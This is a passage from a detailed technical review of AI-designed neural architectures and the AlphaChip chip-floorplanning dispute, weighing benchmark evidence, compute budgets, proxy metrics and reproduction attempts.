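The table has one score per model, with no repeated training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. Among the human baselines, Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points on the average of seven benchmarks at 340 million parameters, but lost by 0.88 on the same seven at 1.3 billion. The larger size may explain some of the reversal, but the whole loss comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Gated DeltaNet scored 54%, while always answering yes would score about 62%. An average lead of 0.97 points from single runs is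 weak evidence, because one erratic benchmark can reverse the order of two established designs.

Perplexity is better evidence for ASI-ARCH because it averages over many word predictions. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, all five AI-designed architectures had lower (better) perplexity than all three human-designed ones. The best scored 15.77, compared with 16.66 for Mamba2 and 17.00 for DeltaNet. The AI-designed architectures probably do learn somewhat more from the same text.

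Even the amount of training text is uncertain. Liu, Nan and colleagues give 15 billion tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, but Xu and colleagues give 100 billion for the same table. Multiplying the reported batch size by the number of training steps gives about 15.7 billion, which supports the smaller figure. But the perplexities are close to those another group later got from Gated DeltaNet trained on 100 billion tokens.

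### Speed and memory

Linear attention is meant to save computation, but the five ASI-ARCH models are slower than DeltaNet and use more memory. On the same hardware at 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet trains on 5,063 tokens per second, while the ASI-ARCH models train on 3,426 to 4,168, or 18–32% fewer. When reading a prompt, they process 41–48% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet, though about as many as Mamba2. Their peak memory use is 16.3 to 22.8 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 for DeltaNet.

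The accuracy table compares models trained on the same amount of text, not for the same computing time. In the time the five took to train, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text. Liu, Nan and colleagues don't report how DeltaNet would have scored with that extra training. The accuracy gap is about one point, so the extra text could plausibly close much of it.

ASI-ARCH writes layers in ordinary machine-learning code and does not produce kernels, the low-level programs that make human designs fast on a GPU. Engineers might be able to speed up the new designs by writing kernels for them. Xu and colleagues list the lack of kernels as a limitation and say there is no guarantee that the designs would match the best human ones even with them.

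### How much was new, and how much was search

The winning designs mostly combine familiar parts in new ways. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, runs DeltaNet's memory alongside paths that handle nearby tokens, and separate gates control how much each path contributes. Gates and convolutions are the most common components in the top 105 designs, while more exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, mostly did worse.

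Liu, Nan and colleagues also traced 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 designs to papers in the system's memory and 44.8% to its own earlier experiments. They class the other 6.6% as original, compared with 10.4% in the remaining designs. They see this reliance on papers and earlier experiments as good practice in a specialised field, and human researchers work in much the same way. But it makes the comparison with AlphaGo's surprising move look strained.

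The cumulative number of winning designs rises nearly linearly with GPU-hours, which Liu, Nan and colleagues call the first scaling law for scientific discovery. But the rise would also be linear if every experiment had the same 6% chance of success, however much or little the system had learned. Random search for designs better than DeltaNet would also produce a straight line, perhaps a shallower one.

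The revised paper includes a more informative test, which compares ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code with a language model. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each had 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH's best training loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. However, 37.4% of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-ARCH had about 4.5 times as many designs to choose from. Its checking and debugging clearly help. Without a comparison at equal numbers of trained networks, it is harder to tell whether ASI-ARCH also proposes better designs.

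Two short reruns of the whole system reached similar fitness scores. This shows that the search behaves consistently, but not that the 1.3-billion-parameter results would repeat. In another rerun, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced people in choosing and summarising the background papers, and the search did about as well. This suggests that a language model can take over that part of the human contribution.

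The researchers also had the system turn its experience into general design rules and apply them to other families of linear attention at 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, but only by 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had started well behind the other two, and its improved version still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba2.

This was not an equal-budget comparison, because nobody gave human specialists 20,000 GPU-hours to improve DeltaNet under the same training recipe. The search had 1,773 chances to find layers that suited that recipe, while the human baselines came from other projects. By 2019, better tuning had put the old LSTM back ahead of machine-designed recurrent cells, and it could do the same for the human-designed baselines here.

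### A team of agents on the same problem

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) revisits linear attention with stronger models and a better comparison. The study used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, organised as a research team. Each agent received a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, kept private notes and could read everyone's results.

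The team had 80 rounds in which to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design published earlier the same year. After every agent had had one turn, the program gave each new round to the agent $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the agent's average contribution so far, $N_i$ is roughly how many rounds it has had, and $c$ is a constant. Recent rounds count for more in both. The first term favours agents that have done well, and the second favours those that have had few chances.

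Two reviewer agents checked each proposal before any training. The resulting code also had to take less than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. The program trained and scored 63 candidates at about 150 million parameters.

The best architecture, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to the layer alongside the matrix. This memory is a single vector that contributes the same information for every query. When the vector and matrix together predict a value wrongly, CFDN corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to fix the remaining error. Four agents contributed to the design. One with a linear-attention profile proposed the vector, building on a published idea. A later revision corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved perplexity but hurt reasoning and retrieval. Another agent noticed this trade-off and reversed the order.

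Liu, An and colleagues used the same total number of arithmetic operations to train each 1.3-billion-parameter model, so designs that needed more operations per token were trained on less text.

| Model | Designer | Training tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity | Common-sense accuracy (%) | Synthetic retrieval (%) | Real-text retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 100.00 | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
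| Kimi Delta Attention | people | 99.24 | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| GDN2 | people | 87.18 | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| CFDN | agents | 87.17 | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

CFDN ranks first in every column that measures quality, ahead of recent human designs given equal computation. It passes the score test much more convincingly than ASI-ARCH, but its margins are still small. Its 1.88-point gain over GDN2 in common-sense accuracy looks large because GDN2 is the weakest of the four on that measure. Its lead over Kimi Delta Attention is 0.63 points. On real-text retrieval, CFDN leads Gated DeltaNet by 0.24.

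The study also shows how a proxy score can exaggerate a gain. During the search, the retrieval test fed the network the correct answer piece by piece and checked whether it could continue, which takes less compute than having it write the answer itself. By that measure, CFDN raised retrieval from 28.9% to 50.0% at 150 million parameters. In the full test, where the network had to write the answer, retrieval rose from 25.8% to 29.8%. In the larger models, the gain was less than half a point.

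The choice of score also affected which networks the team found. A separate search that rewarded only perplexity produced a network with better perplexity than CFDN on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (46.4 compared with 52.3), but it did worse than CFDN on reasoning and retrieval.

Liu, An and colleagues credit part of the success to how the team of agents was organised. Their score for a design measures its average improvement over GDN2, scaled by the typical variation in each test. The full team reached 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team without the disciplinary profiles, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when agents simply took turns. Each arrangement was tried in only one search, so luck could explain much of the difference, since a single fortunate idea sets the best score.

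### Agents that arrange blocks and agents that write search spaces

Researchers at Meta gave agents the more restricted job of combining basic building blocks into networks. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, AIRA-Compose, in which 11 agents had 24 hours to design million-parameter networks. The researchers then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At 1 billion, one Transformer-based design improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, Meta's 2024 Transformer, and a hybrid of Transformer and Mamba layers improved it by 3.8%.

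Part of that gain may be achievable without agents. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) uses a more conventional search that also explores small networks and enlarges the best ones, and it reports average gains of up to 2–2.1% over Llama 3.2. The two sets of tests may differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Pepe and colleagues report, however, that their designs beat Composer's at 1 billion parameters. They also compare a hybrid design of their own with Nemotron-2, which is a closer match than Llama because it is also a hybrid. They find that theirs scales 23% faster, which roughly means that it gains more from added computation.

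Agents fell short of people when they had to invent mechanisms. In the companion system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long inputs. On the Long Range Arena benchmark, their best designs came within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text.

Critics had objected that the older methods depended on search spaces built by people. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses this weakness with a system called AgentNAS. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 first designs a complete network, then divides it into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An ordinary evolutionary search, the same kind that produced AmoebaNet, then looks for the best combination.

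AgentNAS was tested on 17 small tasks, from classifying images to predicting fluid flow, and compared with rival methods using scores from earlier papers. It had the best result on 11. The benchmark supplies a network designed by experts for ten of the tasks, and AgentNAS beat it on all ten. But on two of those ten, the expert network is a weak baseline, since it did worse than WideResNet, a general-purpose image network. The main results also come from a single run per task.

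On the other seven tasks, the language model was not told what the data represented. It had only the input and output shapes, the scoring rule and whatever it could work out by examining the data. AgentNAS won the three tasks for which the benchmark's designers considered it nearly impossible for an expert to build a good network from domain knowledge. Older search methods won the other four.

The language model's first design beat every published rival on 10 of the 17 tasks. The evolutionary search then improved on it in most cases, sometimes by a lot. On one task, classifying images projected onto a sphere, the search cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model's designs improve quickly and then stall, while conventional search keeps finding better ones. They also found that weaker language models sometimes fail to write a usable search space.

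In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), agents built image classifiers without a starting network or a search space. The classifiers reached test errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than those of the automated methods in the paper's comparison. However, a hand-designed Shake-Shake network trained with cutout had already reached about 15.2% on CIFAR-100 in 2017.

### Use in large models

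Some large models now use linear attention designed by humans. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi Delta Attention for its own models. By comparison, the largest agent-designed networks in the studies above have 3 billion parameters.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any frontier model uses an architecture that agents found, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their leading models secret. The ASI-ARCH group published its code and designs, so anyone can try them. Meta's designs were harder to adopt because, according to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, the researchers had released neither code nor trained weights when the paper appeared.

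## Google's AlphaChip and the dispute over chip floorplanning

Anyone with enough computing time can retrain a published network, so outsiders could check most of the architectures in the last two sections. Claims about chip design are harder to check because companies keep their circuits secret. The best-known claim comes from Google. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), published in *Nature*, reported that a program trained by reinforcement learning could lay out parts of Google's AI chips in under six hours. It described the layouts as superior or comparable to those of human engineers, who needed months. Google later named the program AlphaChip. Other researchers have disputed the result since 2022, and much of the argument concerns simulated annealing, a search method from 1983.

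### The floorplanning problem

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with a function such as arithmetic or memory control. A netlist lists a block's components and the wires between them. Most of the components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. A block also has up to a few hundred macros, which are much larger ready-made units, mainly memories. Floorplanning, or macro placement, means deciding where the macros go. Commercial software then arranges the standard cells around them and routes the wires.

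Designers want short wires because long ones slow down signals and use more power. Packing connected components together shortens the wires but raises density (the share of an area that components fill) and congestion (the share of the local wiring tracks that the wires need). Where congestion is too high, some wires must take detours, or the software can't fit them in at all.

The number of possible arrangements is a poor measure of how hard it is to place components on a chip. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare the more than $10^{2500}$ ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares with about $10^{360}$ for the game of Go. But the standard cells have far more possible arrangements than the macros, and ordinary software places them well because it can treat each one as a point and move it smoothly towards a better position. Macros are harder to place because they are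 too big to treat this way. Feedback is also slow, since commercial tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout.

### How AlphaChip works

The program starts by simplifying the block. It groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip area into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30. A graph neural network then converts the netlist into vectors. Each macro or cluster $i$ begins with a vector $v_i$ of features such as its type and size, and the network repeats two updates:

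$$e_{ij}=f(v_i,v_j,w_{ij}),\qquad v_i=\operatorname{mean}_j(e_{ij}).$$

Here $f$ is a learned layer and $w_{ij}$ is a learned weight. The first update computes a vector for each connection from the two components it joins, and the second sets each component's vector to the average of its connections' vectors. After several rounds, a macro's vector reflects the circuit beyond its immediate neighbours as well as the neighbours themselves. The researchers first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, then built it into the policy that places the macros.

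To produce one layout, the program does the following:

1. It takes the largest macro that it has not yet placed.
2. The policy gives a probability to every grid square. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or push density above 60%.
3. It draws a square, puts the macro there and moves on to the next one.
4. After the last macro, it places the clusters of standard cells with a force-directed method, which treats wires as springs that pull connected components together and pushes overlapping ones apart.
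5. It scores the finished layout and adjusts the policy.

The score is

$$R=-\text{wirelength}-\lambda\,\text{congestion}-\gamma\,\text{density},$$

with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.01. Without the minus signs, this is the proxy cost, which the program tries to make as low as possible. For wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the components that a wire connects and adds its width to its height. A wire joining grid squares (2, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 7) has a rectangle four squares wide and five high, so its length counts as 9. For congestion, the program routes the wires by a simple rule and averages the most crowded 10% of squares. These are rough estimates, but the policy needs tens of thousands of scored layouts, far too many for commercial tools.

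AlphaChip learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more cautious relative of the rule behind the 2016 architecture search. A second network predicts the final score from each partial layout, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how far the result exceeded that prediction. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, give the quantity that training maximises as

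$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of a choice divided by its old one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a good choice by more than 20% in one update earns nothing extra, so a single lucky layout can't change the policy much.

Unlike earlier placement software, AlphaChip can apply what it learns on one chip to the next. The researchers pre-trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks from TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's AI chips). The pre-trained policy can lay out an unfamiliar block in less than a second. To get a better layout, the program fine-tunes the policy by training it further on that block alone, for up to six hours on 16 GPUs. Pre-training on 20 blocks gave better layouts than pre-training on two or five. A policy trained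 from scratch still had a higher proxy cost after 24 hours than a pre-trained one after 12.

### The results in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks it had not seen in pre-training. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those produced by RePlAce, an academic program that models components as electric charges repelling one another. A commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the results.

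The table reports timing as negative slack, which is how late signals arrive. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the largest of these delays, and total negative slack (TNS) is their sum. Lower is better in every column.

| Block | Layout by | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlphaChip | 84 | 23.3 | 1.682 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 |
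| 1 | people | 136 | 47.6 | 1.681 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 1.693 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 |
| 2 | AlphaChip | 59 | 170.0 | 0.695 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 |
| 2 | people | 75 | 98.1 | 0.830 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 0.786 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 |
| 3 | AlphaChip | 11 | 2.2 | 0.868 | 1.38 | 20.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | people | 18 | 0.2 | 0.870 | 1.42 | 20.74 | 0.22 |
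| 3 | RePlAce | 193 | 3.9 | 0.867 | 1.36 | 18.84 | 0.19 |
| 4 | AlphaChip | 52 | 0.7 | 0.943 | 2.21 | 28.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | people | 58 | 17.9 | 0.948 | 2.17 | 29.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 58 | 11.2 | 0.944 | 2.21 | 27.37 | 0.03 |
| 5 | AlphaChip | 68 | 141.0 | 1.472 | 3.28 | 36.59 | 0.01 |
| 5 | people | 107 | 97.2 | 1.481 | 3.23 | 37.99 | 0.00 |
| 5 | RePlAce | 156 | 254.6 | 1.477 | 3.24 | 31.83 | 0.04 |

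AlphaChip's layouts have lower WNS than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks but higher TNS on three. They use less power on three blocks and more on two. Their wires are 2–6% shorter on three blocks and 0.3% longer on the other two. The only large gain is on block 2, where AlphaChip's layout uses 16% less area and 12% less power. "Superior or comparable" is a fair description of these figures, but they don't support Google's current description of AlphaChip's layouts as "superhuman".

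The time saved looks more impressive than the difference in quality. The six-hour figure excludes pre-training, but one pre-trained policy can be used for many blocks. It's less clear how long the human work took, since the 2020 version gives several weeks and the *Nature* version several months.

RePlAce produced the shortest wires on blocks 3, 4 and 5. But the researchers judged its layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable, because a layout with worst negative slack (WNS) well above 150 picoseconds, or congestion above 1%, will fail later in the design process. They had run RePlAce without its option for improving timing.

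### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and changes it a little at a time. It might swap two macros, shift one to another square or flip one over. If the change lowers the cost, the program keeps it. If the change raises the cost by $\Delta$, the program still keeps it with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which falls gradually during the run. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into an orderly structure. If $T$ starts at 0.005, the program initially has a 37% chance of accepting a change that adds 0.005 to the cost. By the time $T$ has fallen to 0.001, the chance is only 0.7%. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program escape from layouts that no single small change would improve. The program does not train on previous chips.

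Simulated annealing, a simple search method, can use the same proxy cost as AlphaChip, so comparing the two tests whether AlphaChip does better than simple search. In 2020, Mirhoseini and colleagues ran annealing 128 times on each of five blocks, with different settings, and kept the best result. They reported that annealing's layouts had on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, and that annealing took 18 hours, compared with at most six for AlphaChip.

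### The critics

A group inside Google soon challenged that comparison. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; current text November 2025) describes the group's 2022 manuscript, known as "Stronger Baselines", in which the group claimed that properly implemented annealing beats AlphaChip. The group's annealer had more kinds of moves and started from orderly layouts, with the macros in a spiral around the edge or packed outwards from a corner. The group used Google's internal code, but its test circuits and measures differed from those in *Nature*.

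AlphaChip developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) dispute this account in *That Chip Has Sailed*. Citing a court declaration, they say that an independent committee at Google declined to publish the manuscript because the experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say that they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the stronger annealer, and that they still don't know how the other group got its numbers. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because the internal circuits are secret.

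Google released a version of AlphaChip's code, Circuit Training, in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and three others at the University of California, San Diego, ran it on public circuits and reported in a 2023 conference paper that annealing and human experts did better. The release included the force-directed placer and the proxy-cost calculation only as compiled programs, so the group reverse-engineered these and wrote their own versions. They also found differences between the code and the *Nature* description. For example, in the *Nature* description, the link between two components is weighted by how many registers (small storage elements) lie between them, while the code considers only direct connections. Cheng and Kahng had a stake in the result, since they had helped create RePlAce, which AlphaChip had beaten.

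In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) reinterpreted both of these studies and compared them with the *Nature* paper, but ran no new experiments. He concluded that Google's method does worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that errors substantially undermine the *Nature* paper's integrity. He also objected that most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results were withheld. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. They deny any misconduct.

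*Nature* began an investigation and a second peer review in September 2023. According to Goldie and colleagues, the process ended in their favour in April 2024, when an editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum in September 2024 and did not retract the paper. This counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it does not rule out that the paper used a weak baseline.

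### Google's objections and the 2025 rerun

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the 2023 conference paper, and Cheng and colleagues reran their experiments to answer them.

| Setting | *Nature* (2021) | Conference paper (2023) | Rerun (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | none | Google's released weights, from 20 TPU blocks |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes generating layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
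| Training iterations | not comparable | 200 | up to 400 |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The San Diego group skipped pre-training because the released code had no scripts for it. Google's team says that pre-training only means running the program on several blocks, and that this was always possible. Goldie and colleagues compare leaving it out to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a policy trained from scratch took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. However, Google's own documentation had reported that training from scratch on Ariane matched or beat the pre-trained results in *Nature*.

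For the rerun, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained weights Google released in August 2024. On Ariane, training from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as starting from those weights. But on BlackParrot, a larger processor, pre-training shortened the wires by 31% in the 45 nm version and 22% in the 7 nm version. On a circuit with 532 macros, the pre-trained policy succeeded where training from scratch failed. Google's objection was serious, and the 2023 results understated what AlphaChip could do.

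The rerun still used half as many GPUs and half as many layout-generating processes as the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues reply that an earlier paper by Google researchers recommends their eight-GPU setup, and that adding more processes makes training faster without improving the result. Also, on Google's own version of Ariane, their fine-tuned AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, compared with 0.787 for Google's best published run (lower is better). It is therefore unlikely that they weakened the method by giving it too little computing power.

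Google's team examined the training curves for four of the six circuits in the conference paper and said none had converged, meaning the policy was still improving or had become unstable when training stopped. The rerun used twice as many iterations and repeated runs that failed. AlphaChip remained unstable, and when it was run twice with the same settings, machine and random seed, one run could succeed and the other fail.

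**Test circuits.** At 7 nm, congestion becomes a problem at lower densities than in older processes, so AlphaChip's cost function may suit one process and not another. Cheng and colleagues added three circuits in ASAP7, an academic 7 nm design kit, and converted Google's Ariane circuit, designed for a commercial 7 nm process, into a standard format. Their summary lists no remaining gaps on any of the four points, which seems generous for this one. Google's Ariane file lacks the timing and layout information needed for a full evaluation, so the complete 7 nm results all come from the academic kit.

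### What the rerun found

Cheng and colleagues measured the finished circuits after a commercial tool had placed the standard cells and routed the wires. They compared AlphaChip with a Cadence macro placer, an improved annealer, and human experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and their own university. The annealer runs 80 copies at once. At nine points in the run, it keeps the eight best layouts and replaces the rest with duplicates of them.

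The table shows the 7 nm results, with AlphaChip starting from Google's weights. Lower is better throughout.

| Circuit | Layout by | Wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | TNS (ns) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 133 macros | AlphaChip | 1.01 | 505 | 105 | 36 |
| | annealing | 0.89 | 503 | 141 | 11 |
| | Cadence | 0.84 | 504 | 146 | 0.04 |
| | people | 1.18 | 508 | 82 | under 12 |
| BlackParrot, 220 macros | AlphaChip | 8.88 | 1,569 | 1,449 | 58 |
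| | annealing | 7.27 | 1,547 | 425 | 10 |
| | Cadence | 6.10 | 1,540 | 240 | 0.65 |
| | people | 6.52 | 1,536 | 357 | under 12 |
| MemPool Group, 324 macros | AlphaChip | 27.21 | 1,402 | 629 | 113 |
| | annealing | 26.90 | 1,402 | 941 | 10 |
| | Cadence | 23.26 | 1,343 | 225 | 1.1 |
| | people | 24.57 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 |

The total area of the standard cells differed by less than 3% between methods. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on timing, and their wires were 27% and 10% shorter. Cheng and colleagues tested each of these two circuits in three manufacturing processes and judged the human layout better overall in five of the six cases. This is unusually close to an equal-budget test, though AlphaChip had the larger budget. The experts needed less than 12 hours per circuit.

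The Cadence tool did even better on wirelength, producing the shortest wires in eight of the nine combinations of circuit and process. A newer version of RePlAce than the one in *Nature* produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in six of the nine and finished in under an hour.

AlphaChip and annealing are closer than either side has suggested. Annealing had shorter wires in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six, but AlphaChip had lower TNS in at least five. Some of these differences are noise. When the researchers annealed the 7 nm Ariane with ten different random seeds, TNS ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, and the figure in the table happens to be the worst of the ten. AlphaChip trained from scratch varied even more, from 60 to 355. Wirelength varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.6% for annealing and 1.5% for AlphaChip, so noise does not explain annealing's 13%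 lead on that circuit.

Annealing also uses much less computing time. If each GPU counts as ten CPUs, AlphaChip's fine-tuning used about 21,500 CPU-hours on the 45 nm BlackParrot, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for the Cadence tool. On Google's own Ariane, annealing's estimated wirelength was 14% lower than AlphaChip's. On a version four times the size, it was 12% lower, and annealing took 10 hours compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

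### A misleading proxy

The human layouts that beat AlphaChip have worse proxy costs. The rerun weighted wirelength at 1 and density and congestion at 0.5 each, with the density weight based on advice from Google engineers. On the 7 nm BlackParrot, AlphaChip's proxy cost is 0.908 and the human layout's is 1.186, mostly because the human layout is denser. A program guided by this score would reject the human layout, even though its wires are shorter and its total negative slack is about a quarter of AlphaChip's. The extra density did little harm, since the commercial tool routed both layouts with few or no manufacturing-rule violations.

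Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy more directly on 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank every pair of layouts the same way and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, so the two agree on about 70% of pairs. For TNS it was only 0.09, or agreement on about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

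Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the conference paper because it used a single old-process circuit and excluded layouts with high proxy costs. The new test uses a 7 nm circuit but still covers only one design and only good layouts, and layouts that differ little are harder to rank. Goldie and colleagues also point out that a weak proxy can still be useful, since language models learn a great deal from guessing the next word. But a language model's developers can test whether the guessing has produced useful abilities. In the equivalent test on these circuits, lowering the proxy cost often fails to produce the better chip.

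The weak proxy affects annealing as well as AlphaChip, since both minimise it. This may explain why the Cadence tool, which doesn't use the proxy, beats both. If so, a better way to evaluate layouts would help more than a better search algorithm.

### What outsiders still cannot test

Google has not released the TPU blocks in the *Nature* table or the 20 blocks used for pre-training. Its team describes AlphaChip as fully open-source, and anyone can run it, but two important parts are still available only as compiled programs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues could find no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by anyone outside Google. Google says another of its teams reproduced the results before the code was released.

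Pre-training is the hardest part to check. The San Diego group tried to pre-train AlphaChip by following Google's instructions, using altered copies of their test circuits. Training failed when they included too many variants of a large circuit, or when the circuit had 532 macros. They don't know whether more computing power would have fixed this. Even when their pre-training worked, it gave worse results than Google's weights. A company that pre-trains on many of its own similar blocks, as Google does, might get much better results than either version in the rerun.

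The rerun also tested the method from *Nature*. Google now recommends DREAMPlace, a newer program, for placing standard cells during training, but Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to evaluate the original claims.

Both sides complained about missing data. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists behind the 2023 results and never received them. The group that produced those results has since published its data and scripts, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results. The rerun passed peer review at a leading chip-design journal in December 2025, which answers the complaint that the conference paper had not been peer reviewed.

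### AlphaChip in production

Google's strongest evidence is that it uses AlphaChip's layouts in its chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 blocks laid out by AlphaChip in the TPU v5e design that Google sent for manufacture in August 2020, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Another seven are in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that AlphaChip's average reduction in wirelength, relative to layouts by Google's engineers, grew with each TPU generation.

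Markov suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its research paper, but that seems unlikely given how much money depends on the TPU. Goldie and colleagues say they spent a long time winning the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than the engineers' own. The team had good reason to be cautious, so its growing use of AlphaChip is strong evidence that the layouts work and that AlphaChip saves effort or improves results on at least some blocks.

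But Google hasn't published how it chooses which layouts to use. If engineers try several methods on each block and keep the best result, AlphaChip could have supplied 25 of the chosen layouts even if other methods did better on many other blocks. The production figures also compare AlphaChip with people, so they don't test the critics' main claim, which is that software that needs less computing power would have done at least as well.

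Goldie and colleagues describe an unpublished test from May 2020 that compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts or either commercial tool.

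This comparison is better designed than the one in *Nature*, and its result is the opposite of the San Diego group's. Both results could be right, because AlphaChip had been trained on TPU blocks but not on BlackParrot or MemPool Group, and its developers chose its cost function with TPU blocks in mind. However, licence terms prevent Google from publishing its results against named commercial tools, and Google doesn't mention simulated annealing in its account of the blind test. The most useful missing experiment is to run the improved annealer on recent TPU blocks, which only Google can do unless it releases the circuits.

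AlphaChip's benefits outside Google are harder to judge. MediaTek, a large chip designer, told Google DeepMind that it had extended AlphaChip and combined it with "the industry's best practices". Google says this sped up development and improved power use, performance and chip area, but neither company gives figures or separates AlphaChip's contribution from that of the other methods.

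## Circuits and processors redesigned by AI

AlphaChip decides where a chip's blocks go but doesn't change the circuits inside them. Other systems redesign those circuits, or the rules a processor follows when it moves data in and out of memory. Some of this work is easier to check than a floorplan, because software can measure a small circuit in about half a minute and can often prove that a new version computes the same function as the old one.

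### Adders built by reinforcement learning

*PrefixRL* (2022), a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used RL to design adders, the circuits that add binary numbers. The slow part of addition is the carry. When people add 999 and 1 by hand, they need the carry from each column before they can add the next. A 64-bit adder that works the same way passes the carry along a chain of 63 steps.

A prefix adder shortens the wait by working out carries for groups of bits. For each group it computes $g$, which is true if the group produces a carry by itself, and $p$, which is true if the group would pass on a carry arriving from the right. Two neighbouring groups merge by the rule

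$$(g,p)\circ(g',p')=(g\lor(p\land g'),\;p\land p'),$$

where the primed group is the one on the right, $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The merged group produces a carry if its left half does, or if its right half does and the left half passes it on.

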